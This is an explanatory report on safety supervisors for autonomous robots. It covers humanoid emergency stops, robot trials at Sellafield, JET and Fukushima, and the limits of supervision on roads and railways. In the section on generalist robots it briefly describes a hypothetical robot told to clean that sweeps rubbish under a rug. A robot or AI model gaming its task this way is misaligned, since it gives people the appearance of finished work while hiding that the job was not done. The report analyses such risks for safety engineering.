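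A four-legged robot can usually lower itself to the floor before the power goes off, although its body may then pick up contamination. This is much harder for a humanoid. Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, studied a Unitree G1, a two-legged robot that carries small cubes in a 3 by 1.5 metre work cell. When someone breaks a row of light beams across the cell's open side or presses the emergency stop, a certified safety controller radios the robot a stop command. The robot then has to reach a balanced standstill and keep its power on to stay balanced.

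Certification relies on ordinary machinery becoming safe when it loses power, but a humanoid robot doesn't necessarily do so. Ding and colleagues call this the "fail-passive gap". In a conventional emergency stop they use for comparison, the final stage consists of two power switches and fails dangerously about 1.45 times per billion hours. On the humanoid, balancing software replaces those switches, and nobody has established its failure rate. Stopping more abruptly doesn't necessarily help, because it can knock the robot over. If the stop command arrives while one foot is in the air, the robot generally has to finish the step before stopping.

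The stop itself took 0.3 to 1.0 seconds, measured on video. Ding and colleagues put the worst-case response, from triggering the light beams to standstill, at about 1.1 seconds. This total appears to allow 39 milliseconds for the radio message, but the system tolerates up to 192 milliseconds before it treats the link as lost, which would raise the total to almost 1.3 seconds.

The difference affects where the light beams have to go. The standard for placing such equipment assumes that people walk at 1.6 metres per second. At that speed, a person covers 1.76 metres in 1.1 seconds and about 2 metres in 1.27 seconds. Even the shorter distance is more than the cell's shorter side. The required distance is greater if the robot is walking towards the person.

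Ding and colleagues also cut communications in four ways, three times each. The robot reached a stable standstill in 0.5 to 1.3 seconds every time and never fell. These twelve successes show only that the chance of failure is below about 22%, with 95% confidence. The team left measuring stopping distance at different speeds to a later study, and it does not claim that the complete system meets a certified safety level.

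Another approach is to predict whether a stop will succeed. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, recorded states while a G1 was working and simulated a stop from each one. They trained a neural network to recognise the states from which the robot would fall or hit something. In most of the unsafe stops in their task, the upper body hit something while the legs stayed still. The stopping program moves the arms into a standard pose and has no information about nearby objects, so the stop can cause a collision.

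On the real robot, the network recognised 94.1% of unsafe states but raised false alarms in 30.0% of safe ones. In simulation, higher floor friction, which helps a wheeled robot to stop, made the robot more likely to tip over. With that higher friction, the network recognised only 74.7% of unsafe states, compared with 88.8% under normal conditions.

Sun and colleagues claim that their monitor can satisfy SIL 2 because, at a stricter setting, it recognised more than 99% of unsafe states. That figure comes from simulation and covers only the prediction, whereas a safety integrity level applies to the complete function, including the stop. Three of the paper's seven authors also wrote the more cautious feasibility study, where they accept that such a monitor can reduce the risk but does not by itself provide a certifiable failure rate.

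If a stop is likely to fail, the robot can fall deliberately instead. In *Humanoid Safe Stop via Learned Stoppability Value*, Long, Abbeel and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 humanoid to stop from many kinds of movement and to predict whether it could still do so. In simulation, 96.4% of 179,650 attempted stops succeeded, but the success rate dropped noticeably at speeds of around 2 to 3 metres per second. On a real robot, the team tested five movements 30 times each. The three easiest movements produced between one and three failures each, the second-hardest failed about half the time, and the hardest failed 28 times. The team had not recorded the robot's posture, so they inferred these failures from the same predictions they were testing.

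When the program predicts that a stop will fail, it switches the joints to a damped mode and lets the robot fall. In one set of 16,161 simulated stops, always trying to stop would have led to 797 falls. The program correctly rejected 766 of those attempts, but it also rejected 1,491 that would have succeeded. With the program, the robot would have fallen 2,288 times, nearly three times as often, though almost always in the damped mode. That could be worthwhile on an open floor if the damped falls are much gentler. Beside a drum of radioactive waste, where any fall could become a collision, trying to stop every time would probably be better.

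## What has happened when robots worked on nuclear sites?

Robots have worked in radioactive areas for years, but usually a person has driven them remotely. The driver can recognise a hazard that nobody listed beforehand, so a successful remote-controlled job is weak evidence of how an autonomous robot would perform in the same room. Far fewer robots have driven themselves on nuclear sites, and their trials need to be judged separately.

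### Remote control at Sellafield

Remote control is well established at Sellafield. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *The new robot helping clean up Sellafield* describes Avexis, a remotely operated robot that entered the Magnox Swarf Storage Silo, the site's most hazardous waste store, to help dislodge and clear waste.

The best-known robot now at Sellafield is Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot. Sellafield Ltd's *How are robot dogs helping clean up Sellafield?* traces its use from a three-day trial in 2021. In 2023/24, a customised Spot entered a C5 (highly radioactive) area for the first time, completed routine inspection routes and brought back images and radiation data. People normally enter such areas only in full protective equipment and under strict controls. In March 2025, operators at a science park in Whitehaven controlled a Spot on the site from outside its boundary, which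 Sellafield Ltd calls an industry first. Pete Allport, Sellafield's head of remote technology, was at the controls, according to The Engineer's *Robotic dog trial at Sellafield paves way for remote site operations*.

Sellafield Ltd's history of these trials does not specify who or what steered Spot through the C5 area. It gives no running times or faults for the trials after 2021, and it mentions no independent supervisor. It presents Spot mainly as a way for people to work from a distance.

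A trial announced in February 2026 was also remote-controlled. RAICo, a robotics partnership that includes Sellafield Ltd and the UK Atomic Energy Authority (UKAEA), had developed a tool that lets Spot take swabs, which are paper wipes rubbed on surfaces to check for contamination. Sellafield's staff take hundreds a day. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority's *New robot swabbing technology trialled for the first time at Sellafield* explains that an operator moved a hand controller and software translated each movement into commands for Spot's arm. The area contained radioactive material, but blue chalk stood in for contamination on the test surface. Spot brought back a sample, so the arm can evidently collect loose powder. The chalk would also have shown whether the robot carried any powder out on its feet, but the announcement doesn't mention a check for this.

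Sellafield Ltd now wants to move Spot from trials into routine work, and much of the investment is going into remote operation. World Nuclear News' *Immersive environment to accelerate UK nuclear decommissioning* (2026) describes a new room in Whitehaven where up to ten people can plan jobs inside a digital version of a building and watch live pictures from robots on site. The room's developers expect it to cut workers' time in hazardous areas by up to 40%. Such facilities could prevent a good deal of radiation exposure, but they don't provide evidence about autonomous robots.

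### Five weeks at a fusion reactor

The most detailed account of an autonomous robot comes from the Joint European Torus (JET), a fusion reactor at Culham in Oxfordshire. From 21 February to 27 March 2024, a Spot robot inspected the reactor hall at 11:00 and 15:00 every day. It took ordinary and thermal photographs and measured temperature, humidity and gamma radiation. *AutoInspect*, by Staniaszek, Flatscher and colleagues, reports that the robot completed 81 missions, walking about 15 kilometres in a total of 19.5 hours. It stayed at its charging dock between missions.

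The team, from the University of Oxford and UKAEA, first drove Spot around the hall by hand to build a lidar map. Their software turned the map into a network of points joined by links, which the team adjusted. From then on, the software chose the routes. The software ran on a small computer on the robot's back.

The team recorded 16 interventions, counting one whenever a person changed the state of the system. Ten were minor, such as adding a mission. One was serious, meaning that somebody changed or restarted part of the system while it was running. Five were "fatal", which here means only that somebody had to restart all the software or the hardware. The longest period without a serious or fatal intervention was 15 days.

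All five full restarts happened because a monitoring program sometimes shut down every ROS program when an operator reconnected to the robot. Operators reconnected often because construction and maintenance in the hall kept forcing them to change the schedule. The same bug could have shut down a supervisor that depended on ROS programs on the same computer, as the Safe-ROS prototype does. This is a practical reason to give the supervisor its own computer.

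An earlier trial at a robotics test facility on the same site ran for 49 days in the summer of 2023 and needed 13 serious or fatal interventions. Several came from a fault in the position-finding software that appeared only after long running, when the computer overheated and slowed down. A supervisor on that computer would probably have slowed down too, increasing the robot's stopping distance even if the supervisor's program was correct.

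Staniaszek and colleagues report an average of 78 hours between serious or fatal interventions in the first trial and 140 hours at JET. Dividing 49 days by 13 interventions gives about 90 hours for the first trial, so the improvement may be smaller than reported. These averages also include time at the dock. The robot needed about one intervention per active hour in the first trial and one every 3.25 active hours at JET. Some faults occurred while it was docked, so these rates overstate how often people had to rescue a moving robot, but they better reflect how much work it did between faults.

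At JET, 571 of 653 inspection actions succeeded. Eight missions failed completely and accounted for 72 of the 82 failed actions. Four of those missions failed because the team had disabled the robot's motion for a weekend but left everything else running. The software tried about 300 times to move the robot off its dock, without success. This did no harm at the dock, but letting a supervisor's stop clear automatically is risky when a planner keeps repeating its command.

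Apart from departures from the dock, the robot failed 160 times to follow a link, but after automatic retries only one link remained impassable. The autonomous controller at JET also had a rule for low batteries, which cancelled other missions and sent the robot to the nearest charger. The Scout Mini's hazard table assigns a similar rule to the supervisor instead.

The team relied on Spot's own collision avoidance, and UKAEA's *Autonomous robot paves the way for future fusion maintenance* confirms that Boston Dynamics supplied it. It was separate from the Oxford navigation software, so it may well have kept working when that software crashed. But it was part of the robot's normal control system, and neither account describes it as verified or mentions an independent supervisor.

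The hall was also less closed than a sealed waste store, because people worked there during the trial. Staniaszek and colleagues observe that workers change a robot's surroundings even in the most controlled environments. A list of hazards for such a hall would have to include people and anything they leave behind.

### A robot that backs away from contamination

CARMA II, a 25-kilogram wheeled robot from the University of Manchester, surveys floors for alpha, beta and gamma radiation. The first version of CARMA detected a patch of alpha contamination only after driving over it.

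In *CARMA II*, Nouri Rahmat Abadi, West and colleagues (2023) moved the detector to about 25 centimetres in front of the robot's body. When a reading exceeds a set limit, the robot backs up by 1 metre, marks the patch on its map as an obstacle and plans a route around it. Backing up is fairly safe because the robot has just surveyed the floor behind it.

The detector reports only once a second, which limits the robot's speed. If the detector is a distance d ahead and reports every t seconds, the speed v has to satisfy

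v < d/t.

With d = 0.25 metres and t = 1 second, the limit is 0.25 metres per second, and the team chose 0.2. The formula leaves out the time the robot takes to react and brake. With the 0.2-second reaction delay and braking rate of 1 metre per second squared assumed earlier for the Scout Mini, the robot needs another 6 centimetres to stop. It could then travel 26 centimetres after the detector reached the edge of a patch, 1 centimetre more than the detector's distance ahead of the body. The wheels touch the floor slightly behind the front of the body, which probably makes up the difference, but the margin is small.

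The published tests used simulated alpha and gamma sources whose positions the robot did not know. In one test, the robot detected an alpha patch, backed away and went around it. In another, with a gamma source, the avoidance software reduced the robot's total exposure by 13%, and the robot still completed most of the survey.

A supervisor could enforce the contamination rule, but on CARMA II the rule is part of the robot's own control software. If that software fails, no other program keeps the wheels off the patch. The separate safeguard in the paper is a person who can press an emergency stop on the robot or a wireless stop at the control station. That person can't see alpha contamination, so they would have to notice the reading in time.

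An early prototype carried out what Nouri Rahmat Abadi and colleagues call Sellafield's first autonomous radiation survey, in an arena where people already knew which areas were contaminated. It marked a known alpha source in the right place on its map. Enlit World reported in February 2025 that CARMA II had since completed deployments in two drum stores. According to BEC Business Cluster's *Robot’s mission to detect radioactive contamination is success*, one area had low radioactivity and the other had high radioactivity. Sellafield's staff had already surveyed both stores, so they could check the robot's results against their own.

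That was a sensible way to test the robot's measurements. The report calls the deployments successful and says the developers were making "a number of tweaks" before offering the robot commercially. It doesn't give running times, faults or stops, compare the two sets of readings, or mention a supervisor.

### Trials away from radioactive areas

Other trials used places that resemble nuclear sites. *Lessons learned* (Mitchell, Baniqued and colleagues, 2023) describes a trial at RAICo1, a test building in Cumbria that reproduces obstacles found at Sellafield. The robots included a Spot, a Scout Mini, a CARMA robot and a small drone. One operator coordinated them through a digital twin, a computer model of the building and the robots that is updated with the robots' data. Because wireless communication in the building was limited, the data reached the twin only after the mission, so the twin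 could not have warned the operator of a hazard in time.

Mitchell and colleagues also reviewed the DARPA Subterranean Challenge, a contest in which one person oversaw several robots searching underground spaces. They group the teams' difficulties into operator overload, communication problems and robot failure. In some cases, the robots reported possible finds 13 times a minute while the operator had to drive machines that were stuck.

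Supervisors could add to this overload if each stop needs a person's attention. With six robots that each stop three times in a two-hour mission, the operator would have to deal with a stop about every seven minutes. But Mitchell and colleagues suggest that one robot in a team may be able to help recover another, which could spare a worker the radiation dose from fetching it.

SafeMove is a system for driving vehicles that carry radioactive material between buildings. Marquez-Gamez, Harrison and colleagues (*SafeMove*, 2025) tested it at a business park near Oxford, on a route of about 2 kilometres with a speed limit of 5 to 10 miles per hour. A person drove throughout, while the software mapped the area, planned routes and tracked pedestrians and other vehicles.

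The paper nonetheless concludes that the demonstrations established the system's "readiness for deployment in nuclear facilities". That claim is too strong, because the paper lists the hardest step, letting the software drive, as future work. The object detector scored 42.8% on a standard set of images and took 27 milliseconds per image. The score can't be used to calculate how often the vehicle would fail to stop, because it is not the chance of detecting a pedestrian.

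Its risk assessment follows ISO 26262, a safety standard for road vehicles, and rates ten hazards by severity, exposure and controllability. The hazards include software faults, cyber attacks and spills in transit, but also cost overruns and data privacy, which are problems for the project or the company. Hitting a pedestrian has no separate entry. The assessment recommends emergency braking and a manual override but leaves a designer to work out when the brakes should act, so in the terms used for the Scout Mini, it is closer to a list of concerns than to a set of rules for a supervisor.

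### Fukushima Daiichi

The March 2011 accident at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant melted fuel in three reactors, and operators have since sent in many remote-controlled robots. Quince, a tracked rescue robot from Japanese universities, was one of the first. Thick concrete stops radio signals, so Quince's operators used a communication cable that unrolled behind the robot. On 20 October 2011, the cable snagged and failed in the Unit 2 reactor building, stranding Quince on the third floor.

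Conditions were worse inside the containment vessels, the sealed structures around the reactors. On 10 April 2015 the plant's operator, TEPCO, sent a shape-changing robot into the Unit 1 vessel. It got stuck after about 10 metres, and TEPCO cut its cable and left the robot there. It had measured dose rates of almost 10 sieverts per hour. At that rate, a Spot would absorb 4.1 gray, a dose one is known to have survived, in about 25 minutes.

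On 9 February 2017, the picture from a cleaning robot's camera in Unit 2 began to fail after about two hours, and TEPCO pulled the robot out. A week later, a second robot lost the use of one of its tracks, probably because debris had jammed it, and TEPCO abandoned it inside. From the noise in the first robot's picture, TEPCO had estimated a dose rate of up to 650 sieverts per hour, but it later revised its estimates for the vessel sharply downwards. Because such estimates can be far off, a supervisor enforcing a radiation rule needs a dose meter that stays accurate at extreme dose rates.

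More recently, TEPCO has used a long telescopic device to collect melted fuel debris from Unit 2. Workers halted the first attempt on 22 August 2024 after finding that the pipes used to push the device into place were in the wrong order. In September the cameras stopped sending pictures, and TEPCO suspected that radiation was the cause. After replacing the cameras, it completed the first retrieval on 7 November with a sample of about 0.7 grams. A second attempt, in April 2025, brought out about 0.2 grams.

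The three damaged reactors at the Fukushima nuclear plant contain 880 tons of debris, according to *AI robots and drones to assist in Fukushima nuclear plant cleanup* (Ida, 2026). The Japanese government and TEPCO plan to launch a consortium to bring AI-equipped robots and drones into the cleanup. The plan could eventually lead to more autonomy at the plant, but it isn't evidence that autonomy works there.

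### Would a supervisor have prevented these failures?

The table sorts the failures by cause. The answers in the last column are judgements that assume a supervisor with a complete hazard list and a sensor for each hazard.

| Cause | What happened | Would a supervisor have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| Cable | Quince's cable snagged and failed, 2011 | Possibly, by stopping the robot when the cable pulled tight |
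| Debris and obstructions | Robots got stuck in Unit 1 in 2015 and Unit 2 in 2017 | Probably not, unless it could detect the danger before the robot reached it |
| Radiation | A camera deteriorated in 2017; others probably failed for the same reason in 2024 | Partly, by ordering an earlier exit and giving up some of the inspection |
| Communications | Data reached the digital twin late at RAICo1 | No, but it could keep each robot safe without the link |
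| Software | A bug forced full restarts at JET; overheating upset the position estimate in the 2023 trial | No, but on separate hardware it could prevent a resulting collision |
| Human error | Workers put pipes in the wrong order in 2024 | No; this needed a check before the work began |

Some failures fit more than one row. Quince's broken cable was also a communications failure, and an autonomous robot might have found its way out without the cable. The missions at JET during the weekend shutdown failed partly through human error, because nobody had paused the schedule.

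A complete hazard list would have been of limited help, because a robot with a jammed track is still stuck even if the list included that hazard. The robots at Fukushima went into wreckage because people needed to know what was there, so a supervisor cautious enough to keep the robots safe could have prevented the inspection altogether.

Most of these failures ended or delayed a job, whereas a supervisor is mainly there to stop a robot from harming its surroundings. None of the accounts describes a robot breaking open a container, but they don't show how often one came close. Staniaszek and colleagues recorded each time a person intervened, but did not report how often Spot's collision avoidance did. Without that number, nobody can estimate the demand rate on a supervisor that prevents collisions.

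About 150 missions started across the two autonomous trials at Culham, and the team reported no collisions. If none went unreported, the 3/p rule gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 2% of missions end in a collision. At two missions a day, that still allows up to 14 collisions a year.

### The missing trial

Four of these cases involved an autonomous robot in an area with radioactive material: Spot at JET, the CARMA II prototype in the Sellafield arena, and CARMA II in the two drum stores. None of the published accounts describes a separate, verified supervisor, so there are no known trials of one in an active area. The verified supervisor for the Scout Mini has run only in simulation and in a university laboratory.

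A site could have fitted a supervisor without publicising it, since safety cases are often confidential and the news reports on the drum stores are short. This is less likely for JET and the CARMA II prototype, because the engineers' papers describe the hardware and software at length. An unpublished supervisor would not help another licensee justify its own.

A drum store that staff have already surveyed would be a good place for a first trial. The supervisor could begin by only recording when it would have stopped the robot, while the robot kept its existing protection. That would measure the demand rate before anyone relied on the supervisor. If each mission produced three demands, a trial of 81 missions, as at JET, would produce 243. If the supervisor detected every one, the team could claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than about 1 in 80. As in the laboratory tests, the team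 would also need overhead video or a similar record to find any missed demands.

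## What fails when the environment is open?

A robot can work in a place nobody has mapped and still be fairly easy to supervise. *Building Forest Inventories with Autonomous Legged Robots* (Mattamala, Chebrolu and colleagues, 2025) describes sending a 50-kilogram four-legged robot through forests in Finland, Switzerland and the UK. An operator marked out an area on a screen, and the software planned a back-and-forth route across it without knowing which parts the robot could walk through. The robot built a terrain map as it went, covering only 4 by 4 metres, and used it to get around trees. It surveyed plots of up to a hectare in less than half an hour. The operator could bring it to a safe stop at any time.

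The forest is an open environment because nobody could have specified its layout in advance. But a robot can usually stop there without causing harm, with no traffic coming up behind it. An open environment can therefore still meet some of the conditions for supervision, and the consequences depend on which ones are missing.

### Hazards that nobody listed

No list of hazards can be complete in an open environment. Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) faced this problem in *SCALOFT* when they tested a simulated drone that surveys an underground mine. They started from a model of its operating domain, the stated conditions under which a system is claimed to be safe. The model includes airflow, moisture, dust, light and methane, the materials of the roof, walls and floor, and moving hazards such as machinery and crew. These options combine into thousands of test cases, often too many to simulate,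 and the range of possible situations is limitless.

Proma and colleagues chose five factors with two values each, such as normal lighting or total darkness, and a person present or absent. This gives 2⁵ = 32 situations. In the dark, the drone followed its route for a short distance, turned a corner and hit a bar.

Even if the drone passed one test in each of the 32 situations, the results would show little, because a single pass gives 95% confidence only that the drone fails less than 95% of the time in that situation. The 32 situations also leave out dust, dim light and moving machinery. Ten factors with three values each would give 59,049 combinations, and at three minutes per flight the simulator would need 123 days to try each one once.

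Carmakers have a standard for this kind of problem, ISO 21448, published in 2022. It covers harm that a vehicle can cause when none of its parts has failed, for example because its camera doesn't recognise a pedestrian in an unusual costume. The standard sorts scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether engineers know about them.

| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Engineers confirm that the vehicle copes | Engineers improve the vehicle or restrict where it drives |
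| Unknown | No harm results | Engineers search for these scenarios |

Engineers look for unknown hazardous scenarios using random simulations, long test drives and records from vehicles in service. They can work on the scenarios they find, but no amount of searching can prove that they have found them all.

The Good–Turing estimate, a standard statistical method, uses a fleet's records to estimate how often something new will turn up. If a fleet has recorded 10,000 unusual events, and 300 of them were of a kind that occurred only once, then about 300/10,000 = 3% of future unusual events should be of a kind nobody has recorded. This assumes that conditions stay the same, so the true figure would probably be higher in a new city or an exceptionally snowy winter. In a locked waste store, the figure should fall close to zero after enough missions, because few new kinds of object enter.

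### Rules that depend on context

The distance rule protects against many unlisted objects, but not against ordinary actions that become dangerous because of who is involved or when they happen. Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* that such hazards will matter much more for generalist robots, which take instructions in everyday language and attempt many kinds of tasks. In one of their examples, a robot hands an uncut blueberry to a one-year-old. The robot's position, speed and grip could be the same as when it safely hands a blueberry to an adult.

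Sinha and colleagues define physical safety as keeping the robot and its surroundings out of a set of unsafe physical states. The distance rule and the two dose-rate limits that Abeywickrama and colleagues set for their patrol robot fit this definition. A control barrier function also needs such a set. For the blueberry, the barrier function h would have to depend on what the food is, whether it is cut, and the recipient's age. Sinha and colleagues consider it extremely challenging to define states that include this kind of meaning, and infeasible to list all the rules.

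They divide the risks of generalist robots into three groups:

- **Contextual hazards** depend on the wider situation as well as the robot's physical state. They range from collisions to "semantic" hazards such as the blueberry.
- **Misalignment** means that the robot violates people's values even though the user meant no harm. For example, a robot told to clean might sweep the rubbish under a rug.
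- **Adversarial actors** are people who misuse or attack the robot, for instance by editing warning signs out of its camera images.

The groups overlap, since Sinha and colleagues use a robot that switches off a building's electricity outside scheduled maintenance both to show why context matters and as an example of misalignment. For a supervisor, which group the example belongs to matters less than whether somebody can turn the context into a signal. That is fairly easy here, since the building's managers could lock the switch outside booked maintenance hours, and the supervisor would only need to check whether it was unlocked.

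Engineers can sometimes also reduce a rule about people to specific checks. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* includes a robot that hands table legs to a person during assembly. To judge whether the person is ready, the researchers had the robot check the person's gaze, hand position and grip pressure. These three checks work because the robot has one narrow task. A robot that might hand over a table leg, a hot pan or a blueberry would need different checks for each object.

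Semantic hazards can also take longer to cause harm. If a robot leaves a blanket on a space heater, the fire may start after the robot has left the room. A supervisor that reacts only to temperature would not respond until it was too late.

Sinha and colleagues deliberately discuss imagined robots, so their paper shows what kinds of rules would be missing but not how often people would get hurt. Road traffic provides a real example. In the US, drivers must usually stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, even when there is plenty of room to pass. In late 2025, the school district in Austin, Texas, reported that Waymo's driverless taxis had illegally passed its buses at least 19 times since the school year began. Waymo issued a software recall that December. A supervisor that checked only speed and distance would probably have let the taxis pass.

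### Objects that look alike

Even a clear rule fails if the sensor gives the same reading for a hazard and a harmless object. Suppose a car's lidar detects something half a metre high in the lane ahead. It could be an empty cardboard box or a crouching child. If the supervisor brakes hard for every such object, another driver may eventually hit the car from behind. In a waste store, the supervisor doesn't have to distinguish hazards from harmless objects, because an unnecessary stop usually delays the robot by only a few minutes.

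Forests cause a similar problem. The four-legged robot's terrain map is "2.5D", meaning it normally stores one height for each 4-centimetre square. One height cannot describe a branch hanging over clear ground, so the software has to either treat the branch as a solid obstacle, which may make the robot avoid a usable path, or leave it out, in which case the robot may walk into it.

Underwater robots often have to rely on sonar, which builds a picture from reflected sound. The pipe-following vehicle in the workshop report uses neural networks to label the parts of its sonar images. Researchers have verified properties of these networks and some aspects of the complete control system, but the report lists uncertain surroundings and limited observation as open problems. A typical proof about a neural network shows that small changes to an image don't change the label, but not that the label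 is correct.

According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, better perception alone cannot remove this uncertainty in open environments. The paper recommends that a program that identifies a pedestrian also report its evidence, its confidence, and the conditions under which the answer is reliable, and that it report "unknown" when those conditions don't hold. On a busy road, however, neither stopping nor driving on is always a safe response to "unknown".

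### When the safe manoeuvre does the harm

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) underneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and the firm's report appeared in January 2024 with a technical analysis by Exponent, an engineering consultancy. Exponent found that the taxi's software had misclassified the collision as a side impact. Cruise had designed the software to pull over after certain collisions so that the taxi would not block traffic. One side camera captured the woman's legs, but the software didn't recognise that a person was there.

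The taxi was trying to reach what engineers call a minimal risk condition. The right way to reach it depended on what had just happened, which the software had misjudged. If the taxi had stayed still, it would not have dragged the woman. When Cruise recalled 950 cars that November, it changed the software so that they would stay still after this kind of collision.

Staying still is not always safe either. San Francisco's fire department had complained repeatedly that year about driverless cars that stopped in the way of its crews. A car that stops on a level crossing also has to move if it can. Before letting a car move again, a supervisor has to establish that nobody is underneath it, which a forward-facing distance sensor cannot do.

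Such accidents can be too rare to find by ordinary test driving. In its recall filing, Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. By the 3/p rule, a fleet would have to drive 30 million miles without such a collision to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one per 10 million miles.

A false alarm can also lead to a real accident. In another simulation, Proma and colleagues gave the mine drone a false collision signal every 20 seconds, and it hit a wall. A wheeled robot in a store could usually have waited where it was.

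### Too little time

Proma and colleagues also delayed the drone's detection of a person by 3 seconds, and the drone failed to slow down as required. A drone flying at 2 metres per second would travel 6 metres in that time. The drone's rule for people was correct, but the detection came too late for the drone to follow it.

Cars have the same problem even when nothing goes wrong. At 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second), with a reaction delay of 0.2 seconds and brakes that slow the car by 7 metres per second every second, a car needs

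13.4 × 0.2 + 13.4² / (2 × 7) ≈ 15.5 metres

to stop. If a child steps out from behind a van 8 metres ahead, the car hits the child at about 23 miles per hour, however good its supervisor is. At 5 miles per hour it would need only 0.8 metres. An inspection robot can drive that slowly on every mission, but a taxi that did so would be of little use to passengers and would hold up everyone behind it.

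On a railway, a robot can be in danger even when it is standing still. Suppose a track inspection robot has stopped between the rails, and a train comes around a bend 600 metres away at 125 miles per hour. The train arrives in about 11 seconds. If it brakes at 0.9 m/s², it needs more than 1.7 kilometres to stop, so the driver cannot prevent the collision. The robot's supervisor would need information from the signalling system, or from a detector further along the line, early enough for the robot to leave the track.

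### What driverless taxis show

Driverless taxis carry passengers on public roads every day, so an open environment doesn't rule out autonomy. Their operators restrict them to an operating domain, such as particular streets, speeds and weather conditions, and publish crash rates. Kusano and colleagues at Waymo compared the company's first 56.7 million driverless miles, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. They found that the driverless cars had 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

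This is much more evidence than anyone has for an autonomous robot on a nuclear site. The Spot robot at JET walked about 15 kilometres. But the taxi figure measures the whole service, including its machine-learning software, remote staff and choice of streets, so it doesn't show that a small, separate supervisor could keep an unreliable car safe.

An operating domain also protects a street less than a locked door protects a waste store. It defines the conditions in which the car is supposed to drive, but does not give the taxi company control over who or what appears there. The company can recall its cars when it starts to snow, but it cannot stop somebody from leaving a ladder in the road. The car also has to detect when it has left the domain, which can be difficult if fog or dirt affects its sensors.

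Fatal crashes are so rare that 56.7 million miles of driving is too little to show much about their rate. The US has a little more than one fatal crash per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its rate is below one per 100 million miles, a fleet would have to drive 300 million miles without a fatal crash, according to the 3/p rule. Kalra and Paddock, of the research organisation RAND, made a similar calculation in 2016 and got 275 million miles, which they said would take 100 cars about 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles per hour.

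Waymo's much larger fleet had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by September 2025, so a lack of miles may not be the main difficulty for long. Deciding which crashes to count is harder. In January 2025, a speeding car in San Francisco hit several stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo taxi, and a person in another vehicle died. If this crash counts against the taxis, the fleet would need about 470 million miles with no further fatal crash. If it doesn't, someone has to judge who was to blame in every crash and apply the same rule to the human drivers in the comparison.

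Philip Koopman, who researches autonomous vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, has long argued that the fleets have driven too few miles to support claims about deaths. Waymo staff wrote the comparison of serious injuries, although the company publishes data that outsiders can check. A major software update weakens the evidence from earlier miles, just as it weakens the evidence from a supervisor's earlier tests. A crash rate can also miss dangerous behavior that hasn't yet caused a crash, such as passing stopped school buses.

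### What can a supervisor still do in an open place?

A supervisor can still enforce rules about speed and distance. In a simulated warehouse described in the workshop report, a monitor checks the distance between a worker and a robot that hangs from an overhead frame. The limits come from standards for robots that work alongside people. The check doesn't require information about the robot's task or why it has come too close.

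The distance has to be much larger when people are around, because they move too. With the 0.2-second delay and gentle brakes assumed earlier for the Scout Mini, a robot moving at 0.5 metres per second takes 0.7 seconds and 22.5 centimetres to stop. In that time, a person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.12 metres. The supervisor therefore has to order a stop when the robot and the person are still about 1.35 metres apart, plus a margin for sensor errors. This is practical in a warehouse with wide aisles, but on a pavement 2 metres wide the robot would have to stop for almost everyone who walked past.

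Such a rule can prevent the robot from running into people at speed, which is useful in almost any environment, but it doesn't make the robot's other actions safe. A household robot could obey every speed and distance limit while mixing bleach with ammonia, another hazard that Sinha and colleagues describe.

Learned monitors are meant to detect unfamiliar conditions. Engineers train a monitor on data from normal operation, and it then scores each new camera image or lidar scan by how much it differs from that data. When the score exceeds a limit, the monitor can alert someone or hand control to a simpler program. It could detect heavy smoke, for example, even if nobody had written a rule about smoke.

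The main difficulty is choosing the limit. If a camera takes ten images a second and the monitor raises a false alarm on 1 in 1,000, there will be a false alarm about every 100 seconds. Engineers could require five suspicious images in a row, which would remove many of them. But collecting five images takes about half a second, during which a car at 30 miles per hour travels nearly 7 metres.

A scene's unfamiliarity also doesn't reliably indicate danger. A monitor may react to a harmless street decorated for a festival but miss the choking risk when a robot hands a blueberry to a small child, because children and blueberries are common in its training data. Learned monitors can become less reliable in new conditions, as Sun and colleagues' monitor for humanoid robots did when the simulated floor had more grip.

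Even if a monitor raised every alarm correctly, the system would still need a safe way to respond. In a waste store, the backup controller of a Simplex design might only have to stop the robot, but on a motorway it would have to steer through traffic, and that task is much of the reason the original software was hard to verify.

### Where does the line fall?

The table compares what designers can usually assume in five places. The entries are judgements about typical sites.

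| Place | Who or what may appear | How the robot finds its position | What happens if it stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapped waste store | Few unlisted people or objects | Lidar and a map | It usually does no harm |
| Railway in use | Trains, track workers, trespassers and animals | Satellites and the track itself, but no satellites in tunnels | A train may hit it |
| Underwater pipeline | Fishing nets, debris and animals | Sonar and motion sensors, with no GPS | Currents may carry it away |
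| Underground mine | Crew, machinery and fallen rock | Cameras and motion sensors, with no GPS | A drone falls unless it can land |
| City street | Almost anyone or anything | Lidar, cameras, satellites and a map | It may block traffic, or another vehicle may hit it |

The mine is an intermediate case. Its owner can control who goes in, and the drone has one task and a known route home. But dust, darkness and moving machinery make the mine harder to predict than a waste store. The drone also needs power to reach a safe state. A wheeled robot would not, but it might not get over the rubble.

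People can also change these conditions. A railway company can close a line to trains for maintenance, which removes the main danger of stopping on the track. The inspection robot's job and sensors stay the same, but a distance rule now protects it much better. The company must still make sure that the robot's list of hazards includes workers and their equipment, and that the robot leaves before the line reopens.

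A nuclear site can also become more open. When workers enter a waste store to repair a crane, the supervisor must handle people and tools that were not there the day before, and doors that are now open. Supervision may be harder in a damaged reactor than on the closed railway, although the nuclear industry generally has stricter rules.

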